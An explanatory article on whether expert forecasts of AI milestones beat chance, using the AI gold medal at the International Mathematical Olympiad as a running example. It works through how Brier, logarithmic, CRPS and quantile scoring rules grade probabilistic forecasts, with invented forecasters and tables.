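# Do expert forecasts of artificial intelligence beat chance, and how can probabilistic forecasts be scored against one another?

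## What a forecast of AI says, and what it would mean to beat chance

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do and when. People have published such claims since the 1950s, often about machines with the full range of human abilities. Forecasters have also put dates on milestones, which are specific achievements that an outsider can check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed AI researchers about a list of milestones, many of which the researchers expected within ten years. That decade is nearly over, so there is now a record to grade. Grading it requires choosing how to score each forecast and what score to expect from someone with no special knowledge.

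The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a convenient example. Each year, teams of six pre-university students attempt six hard problems for a maximum of 42 points, and about 8% of contestants win gold. On 21 July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that a Google DeepMind system had scored 35 points, enough for gold. The Olympiad's own coordinators marked its solutions. A year earlier, the company's systems had scored 28, enough for silver. People had been forecasting an AI gold medal for years, in nearly every form a forecast can take.

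### The forms of an answer

Some statements about the future are too vague to grade as forecasts. Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold*, published as the 2020 Olympiad opened, suggested that the contest "may" be the last without an AI competitor. No outcome would contradict "may".

The simplest forecast that can be graded is a single date. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet on one, and a deadline like that is either met or missed. But a date alone doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that one person "predicts" the year in which human-level AI becomes more likely than not, while another names the year in which it seems almost certain. If both name 2040, they disagree a great deal.

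A median year removes that ambiguity because it is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. But it doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. One person with a median of 2026 may be nearly certain the event will happen between 2025 and 2027, while another may think 2060 quite possible. Surveys therefore often ask for the years by which the respondent gives the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. For the Olympiad, a researcher might have answered 2024, 2027 and 2045.

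A forecast can also give the probability that something will happen by a fixed date. Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, made such forecasts after arguing about how AI would progress. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as 16%.

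The fullest answer is a forecast distribution, which spreads probability over all possible dates. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on a public forecasting platform, collected such distributions. In March 2025 the combined forecast of 284 people had its median in 2026. The middle half of the probability ran from 2025 to 2028, and 0.8% of it lay after 2099. Readers can calculate the simpler forms of forecast from a distribution, including a yes-or-no probability for any deadline (here, roughly a quarter by 2025). But they can't recover a distribution from one of the simpler forms. For example, Christiano's 8% by 2025 is consistent with his expecting gold in 2027 or in 2050.

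### What counts as the event

Resolution means settling a forecasting question once its outcome is known, and it depends heavily on the question's wording. The Metaculus question requires an open-source system, which Google's was not. The $500 bet used Metaculus's conditions except that one, and the two sides named an adjudicator in case they could not agree. Yudkowsky had also objected to an open-source requirement because it could prevent a "yes" even if the technical capability existed, and he tied his 16% to the capability. On a separate Metaculus question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, fifteen forecasters gave a median date of 21 November 2025, with 7.1% of the probability after the start of 2030.

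One of Metaculus's conditions is that the system must take the most recent Olympiad, so that its developers cannot have trained it on the published problems.

Small changes to the task can also change the forecast. Christiano gave 8% to an AI winning a gold medal but only 4% to an AI solving the single hardest problem, which his procedure usually identified as problem 6. A system can win gold without solving that problem. The models that reached gold in 2025 all failed on problem 6, as *Hurtling through 2026* recounts, and a year later several systems had perfect scores of 42.

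Differences in definition matter little for a contest with a marking scheme, but they can make forecasts of "human-level AI" impossible to compare. AI Impacts quotes two researchers answering the same interviewer. Pei Wang took the phrase to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles, and Nils Nilsson took it to mean a machine able to do around 80% of human jobs. A grader who compared their dates would be comparing forecasts of different events.

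### Why one outcome cannot refute a probability

If someone says that AI will first win gold in 2030, the medal of 2025 proves them wrong. Christiano gave gold by 2025 an 8% chance, and the medal does not prove him wrong, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. A single event can prove a forecaster wrong only if they said 0% or 100%. Similarly, an event that falls outside the middle half of a forecaster's distribution over dates does not prove the distribution wrong, because half of all events should fall outside even when the forecaster's distributions are exactly right.

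This leaves two ways to test a forecaster's probabilities. The first is to collect many questions. If a forecaster gives 8% to each of fifty unrelated events, about four should happen if 8% is right, and about eight if 16% is closer. Luck typically moves either count by two or three, so even fifty questions only roughly distinguish 8% from 16%.

The second way is to compare the forecaster with a rival. Yudkowsky assigned twice the probability that Christiano did to an AI winning the gold medal, and Christiano agreed beforehand that a gold would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit, where a bit is a factor of two. If no AI had won, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. One bit from one question is weak evidence about whose general picture of AI is better. Christiano first wrote that someone who had trusted the two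 men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter suggested a factor closer to 1.05, because neither man had put much work into the question, and Christiano largely conceded the point.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good in two separate ways over many questions. The first is calibration, which means that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. For distributions over dates, the outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth of them before the forecaster's 10% date and half before the median. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis that applied this check to Metaculus's tournament questions about AI.

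Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. Calibration without it is worth very little. Take 100 yes-or-no questions about AI milestones, of which 30 turn out "yes", and three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% on all 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% on 20 questions, 15% on the other 80 | 18 of 20, and 12 of 80 | 0.12 |
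| Cat | 55% on Ben's 20 questions, 45% on the other 80 | 18 of 20, and 12 of 80 | 0.22 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but she knows only how often milestones arrive on time, not which ones will, so her forecasts can't help anyone choose between two of them. Ben is just as well calibrated and also knows which milestones are more likely to arrive on time. Cat sorts the milestones exactly as Ben does, but her probabilities are so far from the actual frequencies that she scores slightly worse than Ann.

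### The Brier score and three values of "chance"

The last column of the table uses the Brier score, the most common way to grade yes-or-no forecasts. On one question it is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$(q - o)^2$$

It is a penalty, so lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Over many questions, one takes the average. (Why the difference is squared, and why a forecaster does best under this formula by reporting an honest belief, are matters for the theory of scoring rules.)

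Christiano's 8% forecast on the Olympiad therefore received a penalty of $(0.08-1)^2$, or about 0.85, and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast received 0.71. If no AI had won gold, the penalties would have been 0.006 and 0.026.

People who say a forecaster did "no better than chance" usually mean one of three very different numbers.

- **Always saying 50%** gives 0.25. The distance from the outcome is one half whichever way the question goes, and one half squared is a quarter.
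- **Uniformly random probabilities** give 1/3 on average. Suppose the forecaster draws $q$ blindly from everything between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the expected penalty is the average of $(1-q)^2$ over that range, which is 1/3. If it does not happen, the average of $q^2$ is also 1/3.
- **Saying 0% or 100% at the toss of a coin** gives 0.5. Half the time the forecaster is exactly right and scores 0, and half the time exactly wrong and scores 1.

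One formula covers all three. If the random forecasts average 50%, the expected penalty is a quarter plus the variance of the forecasts:

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The variance is 0 for someone who always says 50%, 1/12 for the uniform draw and 1/4 for the coin, which gives expected Brier scores of 0.25, about 0.33 and 0.5. The same formula gives about 0.36 for a person who picks at random among the 10%, 50% and 90% options on a survey form. All of these forecasters know equally little, but some express more confidence than others, and the Brier score penalizes them for it. A claim that someone beat chance therefore has to state which score counts as chance, and 0.25 is the hardest of the first three to beat.

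### Hard questions give good forecasters bad scores

Suppose now that a forecaster is perfectly calibrated and gives an event the probability $p$. With probability $p$ it happens, and the penalty is $(1-p)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it does not, and the penalty is $p^2$. The expected score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

| Probability $p$ | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 |
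| 10% or 90% | 0.09 |
| 2% or 98% | 0.02 |

A Brier score is weak evidence of skill unless you know which questions were forecast. When an event's true probability is 50%, an ideal forecaster scores exactly as well as someone who says 50% to everything. Anyone whose questions are mostly close calls will therefore average about 0.25, however skilled, a point Metaculus uses in analysing its own record on AI. If the questions are about very unlikely events, nearly everyone gets an excellent score, including people who know only that such events seldom happen.

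One name for $p$ is the "true probability" of the event. A commenter on Metaculus's analysis objected to the phrase, since even a coin toss has a true probability of 0 or 1 for someone who knows enough about the throw. Metaculus agreed that the phrase was somewhat silly but kept it. The objection matters in practice because it means that difficulty depends partly on what a forecaster could have known at the time. An AI gold medal by 2025 was much easier to predict in March 2025, after the silver medal, than in 2021.

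### Better than what?

Asking whether the experts are any good can mean asking whether they beat chance, a simple rule, or another forecaster. People often answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another.

Chance, meaning a forecast of 50% on every question, is easy to beat when most of the answers are "no". Ann beat it with her 0.21. A simple rule that uses a little public information and no judgement, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the present trend will continue, can be much harder to beat. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. The paper also gives grounds for hoping that AI is different, since progress in computer hardware and in several areas of AI performance had been fairly regular, and experts could use that regularity in their forecasts. But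 a rule that extrapolates the trend uses it too, so regular progress alone does not give experts an advantage over the rule.

The Olympiad shows how the answers can differ on a single question. Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities for a gold by 2025, and so did two groups in a 2022 forecasting tournament, one of experts in the subject and one of superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the two groups' probabilities. The wordings and dates of the forecasts differ a little, so the comparison is rough.

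| Forecast | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| "No change" | 0% | 1.00 |

Every person and group in the table did worse than the 50% forecast and better than a rule that assumes no change. Yudkowsky beat Christiano, and the experts beat the superforecasters.

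The ranking was different on the 38 questions of that tournament that had resolved, which covered subjects from AI to nuclear weapons. Individual experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But neither beat the no-change rule that comes last in the table, or a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the two rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

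## How scoring rules grade probabilities and distributions

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that weather forecasters were "hedging" or "playing the system". They often found it easier to work out which forecast would get a good grade than to work out the weather. Brier proposed a squared penalty so that forecasters would have no reason to report anything except what they believed.

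A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ but reports $q$. If $S(q,1)$ is the penalty when the event happens and $S(q,0)$ the penalty when it does not, the forecaster expects a penalty of

$$S(q;p) = p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0)$$

The rule is proper if an honest report is never worse than any other, so that $S(p;p) \le S(q;p)$ for every $q$. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report is worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with first looking for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with first stating the condition clearly, in 1956.

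Whether a scoring rule can be gamed matters to the grader even when forecasters gain nothing from a good score, as is usually the case for AI researchers who answer a survey. Under an improper rule, someone who exaggerates can expect a better score than an equally well-informed person who doesn't, and the grader will then mistake exaggeration for skill.

### Why the penalty is squared

With the Brier score, the forecaster's expected penalty is

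$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term is also the expected penalty for misreporting. Someone who believes 70% but reports 90% expects a score 0.04 worse than if they had reported 70%.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: $-\log q$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

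$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this expression with respect to $q$ is $(q-p)/(q(1-q))$. The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above $p$, so the expression is lowest at $q=p$, and this rule is strictly proper too.

The absolute error, $|q-o|$, looks just as reasonable. It is simply the distance between the forecast and the outcome. But its expected value is

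$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p+(1-2p)q$$

which is a straight line in $q$, and a sloping straight line is lowest at one of its ends. Anyone who believes an event is more likely than not should therefore report 100%. The table gives the expected penalties for someone who believes 70%.

| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | **0.61** | 0.42 |
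| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** |

### The general recipe

The Brier and logarithmic scores are two of infinitely many proper rules. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage described how to construct them, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, gave a rigorous version. (They treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better. Their formulas appear here with the sign reversed.)

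Any smooth arch over the interval from 0 to 1 gives a scoring rule for yes-or-no questions. The arch's height at $p$ is the penalty that an honest forecaster with belief $p$ expects. The tangent to the arch at the reported probability $q$ gives the penalty for each outcome. Its height at $p=1$ is the penalty if the event happens, and its height at $p=0$ is the penalty if it does not. For the Brier score, the arch is $p(1-p)$, which rises from 0 to 0.25 in the middle and falls back to 0. At $q=0.7$ this arch has height 0.21 and slope −0.4, so the tangent has height 0.09 at $p=1$ and 0.49 at $p=0$, which are the squared errors $0.3^2$ and $0.7^2$.

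The drawing shows why the rule is proper. If a forecaster believes $p$ and reports $q$, the expected penalty is the height at $p$ of the tangent that touches the arch at $q$. The tangent lies above the arch everywhere except where it touches, so the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports $p$.

The arch also shows why information helps. Suppose a forecaster who assigns 50% to an event is about to learn something that will move them to 30% or 70%, with equal chances. Their expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21, because the arch is lower on both sides than in the middle. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the curvature guarantees this benefit.

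A scoring rule stays proper only if the forecaster's reward is proportional to the score, so a prize for first place makes it improper. MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, describes this happening in his department's football prediction tournaments. A player in second or third place near the end has reason to make forecasts bolder than their beliefs, since they can win only with a lucky streak. MacKay was leading in the first tournament, so he switched to more cautious probabilities for the last few games. He then noticed that his new numbers were almost exactly the bookmakers', and that his closest rival had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities all along. His remedy is to collect all the forecasts in advance.

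### What a Brier score is made of

Brier tried his rule on ten actual forecasts of rain, and it rained in three of the ten cases. On the scale from 0 to 1, the forecasts scored about 0.095. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score, so his paper has 0.19.) Someone who couldn't tell one day from another would have done best by forecasting a 30% chance every time, for a score of 0.21.

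A formula usually named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates the parts of such a comparison. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let group $k$ contain $N_k$ of the $N$ forecasts, all with the probability $q_k$, and let $f_k$ be the share of its events that happened. Let $f$ be the share that happened overall. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = f(1-f) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (f_k-f)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k (q_k-f_k)^2$$

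The first term is uncertainty, which depends only on the events. The second is discrimination, which is large when the groups have very different outcomes. (It is usually called "resolution", which here doesn't mean settling a question.) The third is calibration error.

The proof uses the same algebra as above. The average penalty within group $k$ is $f_k(1-q_k)^2+(1-f_k)q_k^2$, which equals $f_k(1-f_k)+(q_k-f_k)^2$. Averaging $f_k(1-f_k)$ over the groups gives $f(1-f)$ minus the variance of the $f_k$, and that variance is the discrimination term.

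For the three invented forecasters who each forecast 100 AI milestones, the parts are:

| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| Ben | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Cat | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.097 | 0.217 |

A reader who knows Cat's record can easily correct her forecasts by replacing her 55% with 90% and her 45% with 15%, which makes them the same as Ben's. Ann's forecasts can't be improved this way. Brier found a problem like Cat's in a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more common after higher forecasts, but it fell after only half of the forecasts of 80% or more, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale.

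The split can mislead when there are few questions. If every forecast is a different number, each group contains one event, and each $f_k$ is either 0 or 1. The formula then gives the forecaster perfect discrimination and attributes the whole Brier score to bad calibration, whatever the forecasts were. Graders avoid this by grouping similar forecasts, such as all those from 20% to 40%, but the calibration and discrimination parts then depend on where they draw the boundaries. Most sets of resolved AI questions are small enough for this to matter.

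### When the Brier and logarithmic scores disagree

Suppose ten events all happen. Dan gave 99% to nine of them and 1% to the tenth. Eve gave 65% to all ten.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Dan | **0.098** | 0.470 |
| Eve | 0.123 | **0.431** |

Dan does better than Eve under the Brier score but worse under the logarithmic score. Nearly all of his penalty comes from the tenth event. His Brier penalty for that event is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and his nine good forecasts more than make up for it. His logarithmic penalty is 4.6, on a scale with no maximum. If Dan had said 0%, his logarithmic score would be infinite and no later success could bring it down, while his Brier score would rise only to 0.100.

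More data would not settle the disagreement, because both averages would stay the same if Dan and Eve repeated this performance on ten thousand events. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Properness guarantees only that the true probabilities score best on average. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes the same point, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Merkle and Steyvers in which changing the rule changed the ranking of competing models.

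The choice between them depends partly on what people use the forecasts for. Imagine a large number of people who each have to decide whether to prepare for an event. Each has a threshold $c$ and prepares if the forecast is above it. Preparing for something that doesn't happen costs $c$, and failing to prepare for something that does costs $1-c$. (With these costs, preparing is worthwhile exactly when the probability exceeds $c$.) If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average cost is

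$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \tfrac12(1-q)^2 \quad\text{or}\quad \int_0^q c\,dc = \tfrac12 q^2$$

depending on whether the event happens. That is half the Brier score. If each threshold instead gets the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, the same calculation gives the logarithmic score. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this way of reading scoring rules, which goes back to work by Judea Pearl and Mark Schervish.

So the logarithmic score gives much more weight to people with thresholds near 0 or 1. Someone who takes precautions against any risk above 2% would have ignored Dan's tenth event and prepared for Eve's. Such people may matter most if the event is a dangerous AI capability. A company deciding whether a product is more likely than not to be ready next year has little reason to care whether a forecast was 1% or 5%.

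One argument for the logarithm, which also doesn't depend on any particular use, is that it measures evidence. As Good pointed out, the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which the outcome should multiply the odds between two hypotheses. The "1 bit" that Yudkowsky earned from Christiano over the Olympiad was such a difference, since $-\log 0.08$ minus $-\log 0.16$ is $\log 2$.

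The same difference can be expressed in money. Suppose a bookmaker had offered fair odds based on Christiano's 8%, and a gambler who believed Yudkowsky's 16% had bet the share of their money that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. Under this rule, called Kelly betting, the gambler would have staked about 8.7%. The gold medal would have doubled the gambler's money. Without it, the gambler would have lost the stake.

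The logarithmic score also gives the same total however one divides a question. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 had given a 40% chance to an AI silver medal in 2024, and a 20% chance to gold in 2025 if the silver came, which makes 8% for both. If both happen, the logarithmic penalties for the two steps are 0.92 and 1.61, which add up to the 2.53 for the combined forecast. The Brier penalties for the two steps are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1.00, while the combined forecast gets 0.85. Question writers can therefore change the total Brier score by splitting or merging questions.

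The practical objection to the logarithmic score is that one forecast can decide a whole comparison. If Dan had said 2% instead of 1% for the tenth event, his score would have been 0.400 and he would have beaten Eve. Few people can tell a 1% chance of an AI milestone from a 2% chance, so it seems unwise to let that difference decide the ranking on a set of ten or twenty questions. A grader who uses the logarithmic score should at least check how much of each forecaster's total comes from their worst forecast.

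### Scoring a distribution over dates

Proper scoring rules can also grade a whole forecast distribution. *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) recommends them because they account for the stated uncertainty.

The logarithmic score also works for distributions over continuous time, but it uses the probability density (the probability per year around a given date) because any exact instant has zero probability. If $g$ is the density and the event happens at time $y$, the penalty is $-\log g(y)$.

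The Brier score carries over in a different way. Let $F(x)$ be the probability, under the forecast, that the event will have happened by date $x$. One can calculate the Brier penalty for each cut-off date and add them all up. The result is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\big)^2dx$$

Here $\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}$ is 1 if the event has happened by $x$ and 0 if not. The CRPS is proper because the Brier score is proper. An honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty at every cut-off, so it also minimizes the sum. Matheson and Winkler introduced the CRPS in a 1976 paper, *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, which extended scoring rules from lists of separate outcomes to continuous quantities.

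Take two forecasters of the same AI milestone. Fay spreads her probability evenly over the next 10 years, and Gus spreads his evenly over the next 40. Suppose the milestone arrives in year 3. Fay's curve $F(x)$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over ten years, so her CRPS is

$$\int_0^3\left(\frac{x}{10}\right)^2dx+\int_3^{10}\left(1-\frac{x}{10}\right)^2dx = 0.09+1.14 = 1.23$$

The first part is her penalty for the probability she put before year 3, and the second is for the probability she put after it. The same calculation for Gus gives 10.56. If the milestone arrives in year 11 instead, just after Fay's range ends, the results are different:

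| Milestone arrives | Fay, CRPS | Gus, CRPS | Fay, logarithmic | Gus, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | **1.23** | 10.56 | **2.30** | 3.69 |
| Year 11 | **4.33** | 5.36 | infinite | **3.69** |

Fay gave year 11 zero probability, and her average under the logarithmic score can never recover from that error. She still beats Gus under CRPS because she was right, or nearly right, about most cut-off dates. She loses that lead if the milestone comes after about year 11.7, and if it comes in year 20 she does far worse than Gus, scoring 13.3 to his 3.3.

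CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, here years. For a forecast that names a single date, it equals the number of years by which the forecast missed. For a milestone reached in year 3, a forecast of "year 5", the median of Fay's distribution, would get a penalty of 2. Her full distribution got a lower penalty, 1.23. CRPS can therefore be used to compare old predictions, which often name one year, with modern ones that give a distribution.

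An equivalent formula makes this easier to understand:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two dates drawn independently from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast's dates and the actual one. For Fay in year 3 it is 2.9 years. The second term gives back some of the penalty for being spread out, which in her case is 1.67 years. Without that refund the rule would be improper, and forecasters would do best by putting all their probability on their median date.

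### Forecasts given as three dates

The quantile score, also called the pinball score, grades survey answers given as 10%, 50% and 90% dates, without requiring anyone to guess the rest of the distribution. If a forecaster names the date $r$ for the probability $\alpha$ and the event happens at $y$, the penalty is

$$\alpha\,(y-r)\ \text{ if } y\ge r,\qquad (1-\alpha)\,(r-y)\ \text{ if } y<r$$

For a 10% date, this means that each year the event comes before the date adds nine times as much to the penalty as each year it comes after. This weighting offsets the forecaster's expectation that the event will come after the 10% date nine times out of ten. For each day a forecaster moves $r$ later, the penalty rises by $1-\alpha$ if the event comes before $r$ and falls by $\alpha$ if it comes after. The expected rise and fall are equal exactly when the probability of the event coming before $r$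 is $\alpha$, so forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by giving the date they actually believe.

The researcher in the earlier example answered 2024, 2027 and 2045 for the Olympiad gold medal. A more confident colleague might have answered 2026, 2027 and 2028. The table shows their penalties, calculated in whole years, for the actual medal in 2025 and for a hypothetical one in 2040.

| Answers (10%, 50%, 90%) | Penalties, medal in 2025 | Total | Penalties, medal in 2040 | Total |
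|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, 2027, 2045 | 0.1 + 1.0 + 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 + 6.5 + 0.5 | **8.6** |
| 2026, 2027, 2028 | 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.3 | **2.2** | 1.4 + 6.5 + 10.8 | 18.7 |

The colleague scores better on the real outcome, even though 2025 is outside the colleague's range of 2026 to 2028. A narrow range that misses by a year can beat a 21-year range that contains the answer. If the medal had come in 2040, the colleague's narrow range would have received a large penalty.

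Scores from three dates approximate a score for the whole distribution. If a forecaster gave a date for every probability between 0 and 1, twice the average quantile penalty would equal the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

Preferring the narrowest ranges among forecasters whose ranges contain the outcome equally often can reward the worse method. Gneiting and Raftery tested this by simulating a process whose uncertainty changes from step to step. They compared methods of giving a range that should contain the next value 95% of the time, using 100,000 forecasts for each method. The correct method produced ranges with an average width of 4.00. A rival method's ranges averaged 3.79 and also contained the outcome 95% of the time, but it shrank its range to a single point whenever the uncertainty was greatest, which is when a user most needs a range. The correct method did better on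 the interval score, a proper rule that combines the penalties for the two ends of the range, scoring 9.55 against the rival's 10.64 (lower is better).

### Should a near miss earn credit?

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability, or density, that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The logarithmic score is local, but CRPS is not. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance to January 1, 2025 and a 50% chance to January 1, 2026, while another gives 50% to January 1, 2025 and 50% to January 1, 2045. If the event happens on January 1, 2025, their logarithmic scores are the same because both gave that date the same probability. The CRPS is 0.25 years for the first forecast and 5 years for the second.

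The case for locality is that the second half of each forecast was never tested. Nothing that happened in 2025 shows whether 2026 or 2045 was the better alternative. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that when judging a scientist's final conclusions one should consider only the probability given to a small interval around the true value. He also proved that, under some regularity conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule for densities that does this. MacKay gives an example with three possible results of a football match. One forecaster gives 50%, 30% and 20% to a win, a draw and a loss, and another gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The team wins. The first forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.20, despite having given the actual result a lower probability. MacKay calls this "rather unfair". (With only two possible outcomes the problem disappears, because the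 probability of one fixes the probability of the other.)

Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's claim debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that take distance into account. The argument seems strong for dates. Someone who planned for AI to win gold in 2025 or 2026 was better prepared than someone who thought it might take until 2045, and a useful grade should reflect that. Dates of AI milestones are also rarely exact. A company may announce a result months after achieving it, and an adjudicator may accept one system and reject an earlier one. Such a small change in date has little effect on CRPS, but it can move the outcome from a peak in someone's density to a gap beside it.

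Forecasters can also exploit the logarithmic score when they submit continuous densities for outcomes that can take only certain values, such as whole years. By putting tall, thin spikes on those values, they can improve their scores without limit. This happened in a forecasting competition in 2005. Asking for the probability of each year instead of a density prevents it.

In a discussion of its AI forecasts, Metaculus said that local rules, such as the logarithmic score, have better theoretical properties but probably add noise in practice. Noise matters less as the number of questions grows, so CRPS seems better suited to small sets of AI milestones and the logarithmic score to large ones. Reporting both would be reasonable, because when they disagree, someone has usually given very little probability to what happened.

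Gneiting and Raftery show how far the rules can diverge on real data. The University of Washington's weather forecasts came in sets of five computer simulations. The authors turned each set into a bell-shaped distribution around the average of the five, and they looked for the best width by multiplying the spread of the simulations by a factor $r$. The simulations agreed with each other too closely. Their typical error was 1.55 times their typical spread, so a sensible factor had to be above 1. The authors calculated the average score for different values of $r$ over 16,015 forecasts of air pressure:

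| Rule | Proper? | Best value of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | yes | 2.41 |
| CRPS | yes | 1.62 |
| Density at the outcome, without the logarithm | no | 0.05 |
| Probability within one unit of the outcome | no | 0.02 |

The two improper rules give their best scores to forecasts with almost no uncertainty, although the simulations were already overconfident. A grader of AI timelines could easily invent the last rule, which counts how much probability each person put within a year of the actual date. It would favour people who put all their probability on one year.

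Widening the distributions improves the score under both proper rules, but the best width differs between them. In some cases the five simulations were nearly identical, so the distribution was very narrow. When the weather turned out differently, the logarithmic penalty was enormous, and only a large $r$ could reduce it. CRPS was less sensitive to these cases.

### Years or log-years

Most people who plan around AI care whether something happens in one year or two, but usually not whether it happens in 39 years or 40. A grader might therefore prefer to measure time on a logarithmic scale, on which going from 1 year to 2 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. With some scoring rules but not others, this change of scale can alter how the same forecasts compare.

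Under the logarithmic score it does. When the unit changes from years to log-years, the density at time $y$ is multiplied by $y$, because a short interval $dy$ becomes $dy/y$ on the new scale. The penalty therefore becomes

$$-\log\big(y\,g(y)\big) = -\log g(y)-\log y$$

The extra term, $\log y$, depends only on when the event happened, so it shifts every forecaster's score by the same amount. For a milestone in year 3, Fay's and Gus's scores change from 2.30 and 3.69 to 1.20 and 2.59, and the difference remains 1.39, the logarithm of 4. Only the difference is meaningful, because the level of a single score depends on the unit.

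CRPS differences do not survive the change, because CRPS measures distances between dates and the new scale stretches some distances more than others.

| Milestone arrives | Fay, years | Gus, years | Fay, log-years | Gus, log-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | **1.23** | 10.56 | **0.30** | 1.24 |
| Year 11 | **4.33** | 5.36 | 0.60 | **0.34** |

If the milestone arrives in year 11, the choice of scale even changes which forecaster wins. Fay wins when error is measured in years, because the score heavily penalizes Gus for the probability he spread out to year 40. Gus wins on the logarithmic scale, which compresses those distant years and makes Fay's certainty that the milestone would come within ten years the larger error.

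CRPS is proper on both scales, so properness is no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice depends on whether a ten-year error is as bad for an event in 2060 as for one in 2030. It is best to choose the scale before seeing the forecasts and outcomes, because a grader who has seen them could pick the scale that favours a particular forecaster.

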